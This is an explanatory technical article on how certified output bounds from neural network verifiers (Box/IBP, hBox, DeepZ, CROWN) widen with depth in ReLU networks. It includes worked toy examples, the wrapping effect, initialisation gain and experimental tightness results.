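# How the sensitivity of certified output bounds grows with depth in ReLU networks

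## What is a certified output bound, and what does it mean for one to be sensitive?

A certified output bound is a pair of numbers, l and u, with a proof that one output of a neural network stays between them for every input in some region. Programs called neural network verifiers compute these bounds, mostly to check whether changing each pixel of an image by at most ε can change the class that a classifier predicts. The allowed inputs form a box around the image, and the half-width of that box, ε, is called the input radius.

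A classifier gives each class a score and predicts the class with the highest one. For each rival class, the verifier computes an upper bound, over the whole box, on that class's score minus the correct class's score. When all these upper bounds are negative, no input in the box can change the prediction, and the image counts as certified at radius ε. A positive upper bound is inconclusive, because the box may contain an input that the network misclassifies or the bound may be too loose to rule one out.

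Exact bounds would remove the ambiguity, but exact verification of ReLU networks is NP-complete. Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) mention in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* that Reluplex, an early exact solver, can take several hours to verify a single example on a network of 300 neurons. Practical verifiers therefore compute bounds that are correct but wider than necessary. How much wider they are, and how they move when the radius or the weights change slightly, depends mostly on how the verifier treats neurons whose input can be either positive or negative within the radius.

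### Stable and unstable ReLUs

The networks alternate linear and ReLU layers. A linear layer multiplies its input by a weight matrix W and adds a constant vector b. Each neuron in a ReLU layer computes y = max(x, 0), which replaces negative inputs with zero and leaves the rest unchanged. The first and last layers are linear, so the layers after the first form a chain of ReLU-linear blocks, each a ReLU layer followed by a linear layer.

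A verifier can easily compute exact bounds on the first linear layer. For the upper bound, it sets each input coordinate to whichever end of its range raises the sum, and for the lower bound, it uses the other end. The next step is to bound the output of each ReLU, given bounds l and u on its input x. If l ≥ 0, the output equals the input, and if u ≤ 0, the output is zero. In both cases the ReLU is called stable, and it is linear over this region. If l < 0 < u, the ReLU is unstable. Its graph has a kink at zero, so the verifier has to enclose the graph in a simpler shape. The rule for choosing that shape is called a relaxation.

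The smallest convex shape containing the ReLU graph between l and u is a triangle. Its upper side is the chord from (l, 0) to (u, u), and its two lower sides lie on the lines y = 0 and y = x. Salman and colleagues used the full triangle at every neuron to solve the verification problem. This required linear programs for every neuron in the network, and their experiments took more than 22 CPU-years. Faster methods keep only one line above the graph and one below it, so they can bound a deep network by substitution.

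### Five relaxations and their many names

Write λ = u/(u − l) for the slope of the chord, so that the chord is the line λx − λl. Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2021), in *On the Paradox of Certified Training*, put the common relaxations into one notation. For an unstable ReLU with input x and output y, the rules are these:

| Relaxation | Other names | Lower bound on y | Upper bound on y | Where l and u come from |
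|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box | IBP, interval arithmetic | 0 | u | interval arithmetic |
| hBox | symbolic intervals | 0 | u | backsubstitution |
| DeepZ | Fast-Lin, CAP, Neurify | λx | λx − λl | backsubstitution |
| CROWN | DeepPoly | 0 if −l ≥ u, otherwise x | λx − λl | backsubstitution |
| CROWN-IBP (R) | CROWN-IBP | as CROWN | as CROWN | Box, for every layer but the last |

Box, the simplest method, takes an interval into each layer and returns an interval. Balauca, Müller and colleagues (2024), in *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations*, write the linear step as mapping the interval [l, u] to one with centre W(l + u)/2 + b and half-width |W|(u − l)/2, where |W| is the matrix of absolute values of the weights. At every ReLU, stable or not, Box applies max(·, 0) to both ends of the interval. Although Box is crude, it is at the core of all recent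 state-of-the-art methods for training certifiable networks, according to *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026).

hBox has the same constants for unstable ReLUs. The difference lies everywhere else: hBox treats linear layers and stable ReLUs as exact equations, so a neuron's link to the network input survives until an unstable ReLU cuts it.

DeepZ also preserves that link through unstable ReLUs, by enclosing each one's graph between two parallel lines. The resulting set of possible values is a zonotope, a box that linear maps have stretched and sheared. Each unstable neuron adds one new independent error variable, and a stable neuron adds none. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (Athavale, Teuber and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example with two hidden neurons whose input ranges are [0, 2] and [−1, 1]. The first is stable and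 passes through unchanged, so only the second adds an error variable.

CROWN uses the same upper line as DeepZ but doesn't require the lower line to be parallel to it. The area between the two lines is u(u − l)/2 if the lower line is y = 0, and −l(u − l)/2 if it is y = x, so CROWN chooses the smaller area by comparing −l with u. When −l passes u, the lower line jumps from y = x to y = 0. Balauca and colleagues point out that a minor change in a neuron's input bounds can then produce a large change in the output bounds.

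Full CROWN runs a backward pass for every intermediate layer, so its total running time grows with the square of the depth. CROWN-IBP (R) takes the intermediate bounds l and u from Box instead, which makes the running time linear in depth. The "(R)" distinguishes the relaxation from a training method, also called CROWN-IBP, that mixes it with plain Box bounds.

The equivalences in the second column are mathematical identities, except that CAP matches the other methods only for certain choices of lower slope. Salman and colleagues show that Fast-Lin, DeepZ and Neurify all use a lower line parallel to the chord. CAP, Wong and Kolter's method, was derived from the dual of the linear program and permits any lower slope between 0 and 1. It coincides with Fast-Lin when that slope is λ, and with CROWN when the slope follows CROWN's rule. "CAP equals DeepZ" is therefore true only when the slope is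 λ, which is the setting researchers usually mean when they write about training.

The freedom to choose the lower slope has since become the field's main tool for tightening bounds. α-CROWN starts from the slopes given by CROWN's fixed rule in the table and tunes them by gradient descent to tighten the final bound. According to LeCates and Wu (2026), in *The Luna Bound Propagator for Formal Analysis of Neural Networks*, α-CROWN underlies the top two tools in the last two editions of VNN-COMP, the verification competition.

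### Backsubstitution on a toy network

Backsubstitution turns the upper and lower lines around single neurons into bounds on a whole network. To bound a neuron from above, we write it as a linear expression in the neurons of the previous layer. We then replace each of those neurons with its upper line if its coefficient is positive and its lower line if its coefficient is negative, collect terms, and repeat for the layer before. When only network inputs remain, we evaluate the expression at the corner of the input box where it is largest. Lower bounds work the same way, except that we swap the upper and lower lines and use the corner where the expression is smallest.

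Jovanović and colleagues work through a network small enough to calculate by hand. It has two inputs, a and b, each between −1 and 1. The first linear layer computes p = a + b and q = a − b. A ReLU layer gives r = max(p, 0) and s = max(q, 0), and the last layer outputs r + s and r − s.

Both p and q have exact bounds [−2, 2], so both ReLUs are unstable and λ = 2/4 = 1/2. DeepZ encloses them as

p/2 ≤ r ≤ p/2 + 1 and q/2 ≤ s ≤ q/2 + 1.

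For the first output, r and s both have positive coefficients, so the upper bound is the sum of their upper lines, p/2 + q/2 + 2. Substituting p = a + b and q = a − b gives a + 2, which is at most 3. The lower bound is p/2 + q/2 = a, which is at least −1. For the second output, s has a negative coefficient, so the upper bound combines the upper line for r with the lower line for s, which gives p/2 + 1 − q/2 = b + 1, at most 2. The lower bound is b − 1, at least −2. DeepZ's certified bounds are therefore [−1, 3] and [−2, 2].

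The cancellation is what the procedure is for. Had the verifier stopped at the ReLU layer, it would have had r and s each in [−1, 2] and would have concluded that r + s lies in [−2, 4] and r − s in [−3, 3]. (The published example prints 1 instead of 2 as the upper bound on r and s, having dropped the "+1" from the line. The slip does not reach the final outputs.)

The true ranges are [0, 2] and [−2, 2], so DeepZ's interval is twice as wide as the true range on the first output and exact on the second. Box gives [0, 4] and [−2, 2]. Reaching its upper bound of 4 on the first output would require r = s = 2, so a + b = 2 and a − b = 2. That gives a = 2, which is outside the input box. Box includes 4 because interval arithmetic does not track that p and q share an input. On the first output, the Box and DeepZ intervals are equally wide, and neither contains the other. hBox matches Box on this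 network because every ReLU in it is unstable.

CROWN's rule for choosing the lower line has a tie at −l = u, which is the case here. The rule in the table breaks the tie with y = 0, giving bounds of [0, 3] and [−2, 2], which are tighter than those of either other method. Published versions of the rule differ on the tie. *Scalable and Modular Robustness Analysis of Deep Neural Networks* (2021) uses y = x in an example with the same range [−2, 2] at a ReLU. With that choice, the toy network's bounds become [−2, 3] and [−3, 3], looser than DeepZ's on both outputs. Both choices are sound and leave the same area between the lines, but the intervals have widths 3 and 4 with y = 0, and 5 and 6 with y = x.

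CROWN-IBP (R) gives the same bounds as CROWN on this network because box bounds on the first linear layer are exact. The two methods can differ only in networks with a second layer of ReLUs.

### The rules side by side on one neuron

If the input x of a single ReLU lies between l = −0.5 and u = 1.5, the chord has slope λ = 1.5/2 = 0.75 and equation y = 0.75x + 0.375. DeepZ's lower line is y = 0.75x. CROWN's is y = x, because −l = 0.5 is less than u.

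All three methods give an upper bound of 1.5. The lower bound is 0 for Box, 0.75 × (−0.5) = −0.375 for DeepZ and −0.5 for CROWN. Box gives the true range here, and CROWN gives the widest interval, although it is usually the tightest of the three on whole networks.

An implementation can raise the numerical lower bound to 0 without extra analysis, since a ReLU's output is never negative, and the 2021 example just mentioned records 0 alongside the line y ≥ x. But the next backsubstitution step uses the line, which is where CROWN has its advantage. Suppose a later layer computes y − x, the neuron's output minus its input, as a network with a skip connection can. The true value is max(−x, 0).

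| | Bounds on y | Width | Bounds on y − x | Width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True range | [0, 1.5] | 1.5 | [0, 0.5] | 0.5 |
| Box | [0, 1.5] | 1.5 | [−1.5, 2] | 3.5 |
| DeepZ | [−0.375, 1.5] | 1.875 | [−0.375, 0.5] | 0.875 |
| CROWN | [−0.5, 1.5] | 2 | [0, 0.5] | 0.5 |

Subtracting x from y reverses the ranking of Box and CROWN. Box treats y and x as if they could vary independently, so their widths add. CROWN's lower line for y is x itself, so its lower bound on y − x is exactly zero. How two relaxations compare on one neuron's output interval is therefore a poor guide to how they compare a layer later.

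### What "tight" means

Tightness is how close certified bounds come to the network's true output range. In *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations*, Baader, Müller and colleagues (2023) call an analysis precise for a network if its bounds equal the true range on every input box.

Relaxations can rarely be ranked by tightness. One is strictly tighter than another if it gives better bounds on every network and every region, and among the popular relaxations Balauca and colleagues find only one such pair, in which hBox is strictly tighter than Box. DeepZ, for example, is not strictly tighter than Box, because on the toy network its lower bound is −1 and Box's is 0.

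The usual ranking of relaxations is empirical. Jovanović and colleagues ran each relaxation on test images at a hundred radii, plotted the percentage certified against the radius and measured the area under the curve. On a small convolutional network with ordinary training on MNIST, the standard set of handwritten digits, the areas were 0.73 for Box, 1.76 for hBox, 2.15 for CROWN-IBP (R), 3.00 for DeepZ and 3.36 for CROWN. They repeated the measurement on seven more networks and describe the conclusions as consistent across all eight. Box was always at the bottom and DeepZ and CROWN at the top, but hBox scored higher than CROWN-IBP (R) on three of the eight.

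None of those eight networks was trained for certification, and such training can make even the methods at the top and bottom of the ranking swap places. The same group trained a fully connected MNIST network on Box bounds and then certified it at ε = 0.3 with each method. Box certified 74% of the test images, DeepZ 25.5% and CROWN 3.7%. How tight a relaxation is depends on the network, so "CROWN is tighter than Box" is a claim about networks that were not trained to suit Box.

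### Width growth and degree

"Sensitive" has two natural meanings for a certified bound, and they come apart easily.

Width growth is the response to the input radius: how much the gap between the output bounds widens per unit of ε, and by what factor each ReLU-linear block multiplies it. Once backsubstitution has reached the input, the radius enters in a simple way. As *Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding* (2026) sets out, if the upper bound is a linear form A·x + c in the input, then its largest value over a box with centre x₀ is

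A·x₀ + ε‖A‖₁ + c,

where ‖A‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the coefficients. The lower bound has a minus sign in front of its ε term. The formula looks like a straight line in ε, and for a network with only stable ReLUs it is one. With unstable ReLUs the coefficients in A and the constant c themselves depend on the intermediate bounds l and u, which depend on ε.

In the toy network, widths are proportional to ε because each input lies in [−ε, ε], which is centred on zero, and there are no constant terms. The width growth is the multiplier of ε. For the first output, the width is 4ε with Box, 4ε with DeepZ and 3ε with CROWN using the lower line y = 0, while the true width is 2ε.

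Degree describes how the output bounds respond to changes in the weights. Jovanović and colleagues shift all first-layer weights by an amount δ in the direction of the gradient, hold everything else constant, and treat the bounds as functions of δ. They shift only the first layer to keep the calculation tractable. For the relaxations in the table, each piece of these functions is a ratio of two polynomials in δ, and the degree is the highest power of δ in either polynomial. If the degree is 1 and the denominator is constant, the bound is piecewise linear in δ.

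In their paper, "sensitivity" means only degree. They introduced it because training with looser bounds often gives better certified robustness than training with tight ones, and a strongly curved response was one possible explanation. Balauca and colleagues, following them, use the same word for the number of local minima in the training loss, which is a different quantity, though high degree might be expected to increase it.

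The single neuron from before shows how the two meanings differ. Suppose its input is x = x₀ + 0.5 with x₀ in [−ε, ε], so ε = 1 gives the interval [−0.5, 1.5]. As ε increases from 1, the Box interval for y − x widens by 3 per unit of ε, the DeepZ interval by 1.625, and the CROWN interval by 1, which is also the true rate. Box is therefore the most sensitive of the three by width growth.

Now hold ε at 1 and shift the weight, so that x = (1 + δ)x₀ + 0.5. For small δ the neuron's input bounds become l = −0.5 − δ and u = 1.5 + δ. Box bounds y − x by −1.5 − δ from below and 2 + 2δ from above, two straight lines. DeepZ's upper bound is 0.5 + δ, also straight, but its lower bound is

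−(1.5 + δ)(0.5 + δ) / (2 + 2δ),

with δ² in the numerator and δ in the denominator. Its degree is 2. The fraction comes from λ, whose numerator and denominator both move with the weights, and the second power comes from multiplying λ by another quantity that moves. So Box is bad in the first sense and good in the second, and DeepZ the other way round.

CROWN happens to do well in both on this neuron, with bounds 0 and 0.5 + δ. Its upper line also has slope λ, but the fraction drops out of the bound only because the maximum falls at x = l, where the chord is zero. Another layer can bring the fraction back.

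Degree also leaves out the size of the coefficients. Jovanović and colleagues acknowledge that this matters but set it aside because the coefficients depend on the particular weights. Their size makes a considerable difference in the DeepZ bound above, which has degree 2 but is very nearly straight between δ = 0 and δ = 0.1, a tenth of the original weight. Over that range the bound moves from −0.375 to about −0.436, and at δ = 0.1 it is only about 0.001 away from its tangent line at δ = 0.

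## Why do Box bounds widen by a roughly constant factor per layer?

Box keeps one interval per neuron and no record of how the neurons depend on each other, so the interval widths follow a short recursion. Let r be the vector of half-widths of the intervals entering a linear layer. When input x_j moves by up to r_j in either direction, the term W_ij·x_j in neuron i moves by up to |W_ij|·r_j. Box adds these amounts over all inputs, so the half-widths after the layer are |W|r. The bias b shifts the intervals without widening them.

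A ReLU never widens an interval, because it only cuts off the negative part. An interval that straddles zero keeps a width of u instead of u − l. If we ignore this shrinkage, we get a ceiling on the output half-widths of a network with L linear layers:

|W_L| ⋯ |W₂| |W₁| ε𝟏,

where 𝟏 is a vector of ones. Box reaches the ceiling when l ≥ 0 at every ReLU. The network is then a single linear map over the whole input box, and its true half-widths are

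|W_L ⋯ W₂ W₁| ε𝟏.

*Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* (Mao, Müller and colleagues, 2023) proves this pair of formulas for deep linear networks, which have no activation functions. The formulas differ only in when they take absolute values. The true half-widths come from multiplying the matrices first, so positive and negative terms can cancel. Box takes absolute values before multiplying, which prevents this cancellation. Each further layer multiplies Box's widths by another matrix of non-negative numbers, even if the true response stays small.

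If every layer has the same matrix W, repeated multiplication by |W| soon produces growth by a fixed factor per layer, the largest eigenvalue of |W|. Real networks have a different matrix in each layer, but when the layers are wide and their weights are of similar size, the row sums of |W| are similar too, so the factor changes little from one layer to the next.

### Ten layers that leave the input unchanged

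Suppose every layer has two neurons and the matrix

W = [[1, 1], [1, −1]]/√2.

If the biases give every neuron the value 100ε at the centre of the input box, every ReLU is active, even according to Box's bounds. Since W² is the identity, any even number of these layers then passes a change in the input through unchanged. After ten layers, each neuron's true range is therefore [99ε, 101ε].

Every entry of |W| is 1/√2, so each row of |W| sums to √2 and Box's half-width grows by a factor of √2 per layer. After k layers it is 2^(k/2)·ε. At k = 10 that is 32ε, and Box gives the bounds [68ε, 132ε] for a neuron whose value varies by only ε in each direction.

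Box is exact on the first layer, where the true half-width is also √2·ε, but its bounds are too wide from the second layer on. The first layer turns the square of possible inputs into a diamond with its corners on the axes. Box replaces this diamond with the smallest upright square that contains it, which has twice the area, and the second layer turns that square into a larger diamond. DeepZ and CROWN would be exact here because they pass linear expressions through stable ReLUs unchanged.

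Scaling by 1/√2 keeps the true width constant but doesn't change the ratio of the Box width to the true width. Without the scaling, two layers give a true half-width of 2ε and a Box half-width of 4ε, so the ratio is still two.

### The wrapping effect

Repeatedly enclosing a rotated set in an upright box is an old problem in rigorous numerical analysis, called the wrapping effect. It occurs at each time step in solvers that compute guaranteed enclosures for differential equations. Khalife, Farhood and Garoche (2026) explain in *Quadratic Characterizations for Reachability Analysis of Neural Networks* that, in ReLU networks, Box admits combinations of neuron values that no input produces together, though each value is possible on its own.

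*Make Interval Bound Propagation Great Again* (Krukowski, Wilczak and colleagues, 2024) extends the two-neuron calculation to layers of any width n, using orthogonal matrices. These preserve the length of every vector, so the network can't amplify the length of any input change. Each row of a randomly chosen orthogonal matrix is a random unit vector, and the absolute values of its entries sum to about √(2n/π). The spread around this value doesn't grow with n, so in a wide layer nearly every neuron's interval widens by about the same factor.

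Box multiplies the half-width by about √(2n/π) at every layer, which gives about (√(2n/π))^k·ε after k layers. The true half-width includes this factor only once, because a product of orthogonal matrices is itself orthogonal. At n = 100 the factor is about 8, so after four layers the true half-width is about 8ε and the Box half-width is about 4,050ε.

The theorem is stated for any sequence of orthogonal maps, but its proof only works for random ones. The identity matrix, for example, is orthogonal but doesn't widen Box bounds at all. The largest factor any orthogonal matrix can produce is √n. The two-neuron example attains this maximum, and random matrices reach about 80% of it. The theorem also doesn't cover ReLUs.

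To avoid the wrapping effect, Krukowski and colleagues borrow two methods from rigorous numerics. One, affine arithmetic, writes each quantity as a linear expression in shared variables that range over [−1, 1], and computes its range only at the end. In their example, A = 1 + x + 2y and B = 1 − x − 2y + z. Interval arithmetic bounds A and B separately and puts A + B in [−5, 9]. Affine arithmetic adds the expressions first, gets 2 + z, and returns the exact range [1, 3].

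Like DeepZ, affine arithmetic represents sets as zonotopes and adds one variable for each unstable ReLU. But DeepZ bounds the ReLU between parallel lines with the chord's slope λ, while the setting that Krukowski and colleagues recommend gives a slope of λ². For a neuron with input in [−0.5, 1.5], using λ² narrows the output interval from 1.875 to about 1.78 but widens the gap between the lines from 0.375 to about 0.66.

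Doubleton arithmetic stores a set as a centre plus two boxes, each stretched and rotated by a matrix. One box carries the linear response to the input, and the other collects the errors from the ReLUs. The method keeps the error box in a rotated coordinate system, chosen so that re-enclosing the errors after each layer wastes little space. Linear layers are exact in this representation too, but the amount of computation grows with the cube of the widest hidden layer's width.

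The team compared the three methods on image classifiers, at points near the decision boundary. They measured the width of the output bounds after the final softmax, which turns scores into probabilities, so a width of 1 carries no information. Their reference was the smallest box around the outputs of 1,000 random inputs from the region, which can only underestimate the true range. Affine and doubleton arithmetic gave nearly identical widths. On the medium and large MNIST networks, affine arithmetic stayed close to the sampled reference, while Box reached a width of 1 at radii that were not very large. Doubleton arithmetic was too slow even for the small convolutional network on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs. The results are published as curves on a logarithmic scale, so they are better evidence for the ranking of the methods than for any particular factor between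 them.

Another way to recover the cancellation is to move the absolute value back outside the product. Alsubaihi, Bibi and colleagues do this in *Expected Tight Bounds for Robust Deep Neural Network Training* (2019) for blocks of a linear layer, a ReLU layer and a second linear layer. They delete the neurons whose upper bound is negative, treat the rest as active, multiply the two matrices and then take absolute values. The resulting intervals are orders of magnitude narrower than Box's. They prove that, for large input dimensions, the bounds enclose the true range on average over random Gaussian weights.

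However, an average does not guarantee a valid bound. For example, ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) equals |x|, which ranges over [0, 1] for x in [−1, 1]. If we treat both neurons as active, the expression becomes x − x and the formula gives the interval [0, 0]. Box gives [0, 2], which is loose but contains the true range.

### The difference gain at random initialisation

An untrained network has random weights, so we can calculate the growth factor directly. *Fast Certified Robust Training with Short Warmup* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2021) calls this factor the difference gain. It is the expected width of the intervals after a linear layer divided by the expected width after the previous linear layer, so it measures the growth over one ReLU-linear block.

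The ReLU layer halves the expected width. When the weights are symmetric about zero, a neuron is as likely to have the interval [−u, −l] as [l, u]. The widths that remain after a ReLU on these two intervals always add up to u − l, so the average is half of that. The linear layer then sums n such widths, each multiplied by the absolute value of a weight. The difference gain is therefore

(n/2)·E|w|,

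where E|w| is the average absolute weight and n is the number of inputs to each neuron.

For Gaussian weights with standard deviation σ, E|w| = σ√(2/π), so the gain is nσ/√(2π). Kaiming initialisation, a common choice for ReLU networks, sets σ = √(2/n), which makes the gain √(n/π). At n = 400 the gain is 11.3 per block, so five blocks multiply the widths by about 180,000. Shi and colleagues give a gain of √n/4 for Xavier initialisation, the default in several software libraries. For one of their fully connected layers, which has 32,768 inputs, the gain is 45.25.

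Kaiming initialisation keeps the size of the signals constant from layer to layer, but Box widths still grow rapidly. A sum of n random signed terms grows like √n because the terms partly cancel, whereas Box widths add absolute values, whose sum grows like n.

Shi and colleagues set the gain to exactly 1 by choosing σ = √(2π)/n. At n = 400, this makes the weights 11.3 times smaller than with Kaiming initialisation. Without biases or normalisation, the network's signals also shrink by a factor of 11.3 per block. They warn that a gain far below 1 would make signals vanish, but in wide layers a gain of 1 already shrinks signals substantially. Their networks also use batch normalisation, which rescales each layer's outputs to a standard size. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that this may weaken the effect of the initialisation, but report that it didn't cancel the effect in their experiments.

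Exploding bounds matter because certified training minimises a loss computed from them. Earlier methods relied on a long warm-up, raising the radius slowly from zero to its target. One version of CROWN-IBP training used 900 of its 2,000 passes through the CIFAR-10 training set for this warm-up. Shi and colleagues needed only 160 passes in total to reach a verified error (the share of test images that the verifier fails to certify) of 65.03% at ε = 8/255. On TinyImageNet, a larger set of photographs, they reached 82.36% at ε = 1/255 after 80 passes. They report that both results beat the best earlier ones for the same architecture, with 20 to 60 times less total computation for training.

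These figures come from three changes made together: the new initialisation, batch normalisation in every layer, and penalties during the warm-up on wide intervals and on an imbalance between active and inactive neurons. We therefore can't tell from the headline results how much a gain of 1 contributes by itself.

### Rescaling makes the bounds narrower but not tighter

To separate real widening from overestimation, Mao and colleagues divide the true output width by the Box width. This ratio, which they call propagation tightness, is 1 when Box is exact and close to 0 when Box greatly overestimates the width. In the ten-layer example, it is 1/32.

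For two linear layers with random Gaussian weights and n hidden neurons between them, the ratio of the expected widths is

τ(n) = √π · Γ((n + 1)/2) / (n · Γ(n/2)),

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to fractions. For large n this is very nearly √(π/(2n)), so tightness falls as one over the square root of the width. At n = 500, the width before the last layer of a convolutional network popular in this field, it is about 0.056. Box bounds across those two layers are then about 18 times too wide.

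The loss compounds with more layers. Mao and colleagues prove that L linear layers have a tightness of at most τ(n)^⌊L/2⌋, where n is the width of the narrowest hidden layer. This limit is loose. If all hidden layers have width n, each additional layer multiplies the expected Box width by nσ√(2/π) and the expected true width by about σ√n. The second factor divided by the first is τ(n), so tightness falls roughly as τ(n)^(L−1). For six linear layers of width 500, the proven limit is about 0.00018 and the estimate is about 0.0000006.

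The weight scale σ appears in both factors and cancels. If we halve all the weights in a layer, the Box width and the true width both halve, so their ratio doesn't change. In a ReLU network without biases, the class scores also halve, so an upper bound on a score difference keeps its sign and no additional image becomes certifiable. Shi and colleagues' initialisation can therefore give training a better start, but it can't make Box more accurate.

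ReLUs tighten the bounds slightly. With random weights, about half the neurons are inactive at any given input, so only about n/2 contribute to overestimation, and tightness rises by a factor that approaches √2 as the width grows. In simulations, Mao and colleagues found ratios of 1.417 for a fully connected network and 1.423 for a convolutional one, compared with the theoretical 1.414.

The separate calculations agree. For random linear layers, 1/τ(n) is √(2n/π), the factor that Krukowski and colleagues found for orthogonal matrices. With ReLUs, the overestimate per block becomes √(n/π), which equals the difference gain under Kaiming initialisation. Kaiming weights keep the true response to a small input change roughly constant, so all of that gain is overestimation.

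In other networks, part of the widening is real because the true output range also widens. Mao and colleagues consider a linear map that compresses d inputs to k numbers and then expands them back to d, along randomly chosen directions. If the data lie in the right k-dimensional subspace, the map leaves every data point unchanged, but it changes a box around a data point because the box also contains points off the subspace. When d is much larger than k and both are large, the true half-width grows by a factor of about √(2k/π) and Box's by about 2k/π. For k = 100, even an exact verifier would give bounds about 8 times wider, while Box's would be about 64 times wider.

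### What training on Box bounds changes

For a linear network with one hidden layer, Box is exact on every input box if and only if, for each input and output, all the paths between them have the same sign. A path's sign is the sign of the product of its weights. Networks with no negative weights satisfy this condition, and so do some others, but it is still very restrictive. A network with no zero weights can't satisfy it if its outputs are a + b and a − b. If a network with d inputs, d outputs and no zero weights satisfies it, only 2d − 1 of the signs of its d² end-to-end responses can be chosen freely.

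Training on Box bounds pushes a network towards this condition. Mao and colleagues prove a version of this claim for deep linear networks. They show that, to first order, a small training step that reduces the part of the loss caused by the radius can't reduce tightness. The proof assumes that tightness is the same for every input-output pair and that Box widths are sufficiently more sensitive than true widths to changes in the weights.

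The experiments are more persuasive than the theorem. For ReLU networks, they measure tightness at a single input as the ratio between the rates at which the true and Box widths grow as ε starts to increase from zero. On a small MNIST network, the relative error of this approximation against exact calculations was at most 0.5% up to ε = 0.05 and 2.2% at ε = 0.1.

They then measured tightness on CIFAR-10 for a four-layer convolutional network under five training methods. PGD is adversarial training, which uses attacked images without certified bounds. COLT combines adversarial and certified training without Box bounds. IBP-R uses Box bounds as a weak penalty. SABR computes Box bounds for only a small part of the input region, while Box training computes them for the whole region.

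| Training method | Tightness, ε = 2/255 | Accuracy, ε = 2/255 | Tightness, ε = 8/255 | Accuracy, ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 0.001 | 81.2% | 0.007 | 69.3% |
| COLT | 0.009 | 78.4% | 0.057 | 51.7% |
| IBP-R | 0.033 | 78.2% | 0.124 | 51.4% |
| SABR | 0.182 | 75.6% | 0.950 | 48.2% |
| Box | 0.803 | 63.0% | 0.977 | 42.2% |

Accuracy is measured on unperturbed images, and the accuracies for COLT and IBP-R come from earlier publications. Box bounds are about a thousand times too wide after PGD training at 2/255, but about 25% too wide after Box training at 2/255 and about 2% too wide after Box training at 8/255. The overestimate per layer therefore depends on the weights, and training can remove nearly all of it.

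Accuracy falls in every row as tightness rises. High tightness isn't necessary for certification if the verifier is stronger than Box. At 2/255, IBP-R had a certified accuracy of 62.0% with a tightness of 0.033, while Box training reached 51.3% with a tightness of 0.803.

Box training also narrows intervals by making neurons inactive. A neuron whose upper bound is below zero passes on an interval of width zero, so training favors inactive neurons. Shi and colleagues observed that Box-trained networks had far more inactive neurons than active or unstable ones, especially after a short warm-up. Too many inactive neurons leave the network with little capacity to classify.

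Depth still affects Box bounds after training. Mao and colleagues trained convolutional networks with 3 to 13 layers on Box bounds at ε = 2/255. The share of training images that Box could certify peaked at seven layers and then fell. Tightness dropped quickly up to seven layers and rose again beyond that. They interpret the rise as a sign of stronger regularisation, which keeps the bounds tighter but reduces accuracy. When they increased the width of a seven-layer network from half to sixteen times the standard, the certified share kept rising, though by less each time. This fits the calculation at initialisation, where tightness falls exponentially with depth but only in inverse proportion to the square root of width.

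On test images, the benefit of width is small. Doubling the width raised the certified accuracy of Box training on CIFAR-10 from 55.85% to 56.18% at ε = 2/255, but lowered it from 34.17% to 33.98% at ε = 8/255. The second result, from the paper's own table, contradicts its statement that wider networks improved certified accuracy in all settings.

### Box bounds inside a 2026 verifier

Few people would now certify an ordinary deep network with Box alone, but the same growth can affect a stronger verifier that uses Box for its intermediate bounds. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, split a network's weight matrices across two GPUs so that CROWN can handle networks too large for one. Computing CROWN's intermediate bounds inside the split sections would require extra communication between the GPUs,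 so they use Box there, much as CROWN-IBP (R) does. They say the resulting growth is on the order of ρ^k for a section k layers deep, where ρ is the largest eigenvalue of |W|.

They tested the scheme on three MNIST networks from the 2022 verification competition, with 256 neurons per layer and ε = 0.02, and compared the final lower bounds with those of CROWN on a single processor. For the smallest network, 256×2, the largest difference was 6 × 10⁻⁸, which is rounding error. For 256×4 it was 5.64, and for 256×6 it was 792. All the bounds were still sound.

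From 256×4 to 256×6 the difference grows by a factor of 140, or about 12 for each of the two added layers. The gain at random initialisation for this width is √(256/π), or about 9. Because these networks are trained and the final bounds mix CROWN with Box, the comparison shows at most that the two factors have a similar order of magnitude. The loss appears to come from using Box for the intermediate bounds, not from storing the weights in pieces. Vorobyov and Ilyushin also tried a scheme that stores the weights in pieces but reassembles each matrix before using it, which lets CROWN compute its own intermediate bounds. On the 256×2 and 256×4 networks, its results matched the single-processor bounds bit for bit.

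## How do DeepZ and CROWN bounds widen with depth?

As long as every ReLU is stable, DeepZ and CROWN bounds widen exactly as fast as the network's true output range. Each ReLU then either passes its input on unchanged or outputs zero, so the whole network is a single linear map over the input box, with the matrix

J = W_L D_{L−1} W_{L−1} ⋯ D₁ W₁.

Here D_k is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for each active neuron in ReLU layer k and a 0 for each inactive one. J is also the gradient of the outputs with respect to the inputs. Backsubstitution multiplies these matrices before taking absolute values, so the half-width of an output is ε times the sum of the absolute values in its row of J. Adding layers widens the bounds only if it makes the gradient larger. Box half-widths on the same network still follow the product of the absolute weight matrices, as in the ten-layer example.

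Most networks leave this regime at a very small radius. As ε grows from zero, a neuron with value z at the centre of the input box becomes unstable when ε reaches |z| divided by the sum of the absolute values of the entries in its gradient. The smallest of these ratios across the network's thousands of neurons is the radius at which the network leaves the regime. Lyu, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Evaluating and Training Verifiably Robust Neural Networks*, found that more than 95% of the neurons in a normally trained network were unstable.

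### What one unstable neuron adds

Suppose a neuron's certified input interval has centre c and half-width r, so that l = c − r and u = c + r. The neuron is unstable when r is greater than |c|. DeepZ encloses its ReLU between two parallel lines of slope λ = (r + c)/(2r). We can write the strip between them as the line halfway up plus an error term, which is a new variable in [−1, 1] multiplied by

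μ = (r² − c²)/(4r).

The error size μ is zero when r = |c| and tends to r/4 as r grows. For c = 1, it is about 0.05 at r = 1.1, 0.375 at r = 2 and 2.475 at r = 10.

The neuron's output interval is never wider than its input interval, because its half-width is r − (r − c)²/(4r), which is at most r. The relaxation widens the bounds in later layers because the new variable is independent of all the others. The next linear layer can cancel terms that share a variable, but the new errors from different neurons share none, so they cannot cancel.

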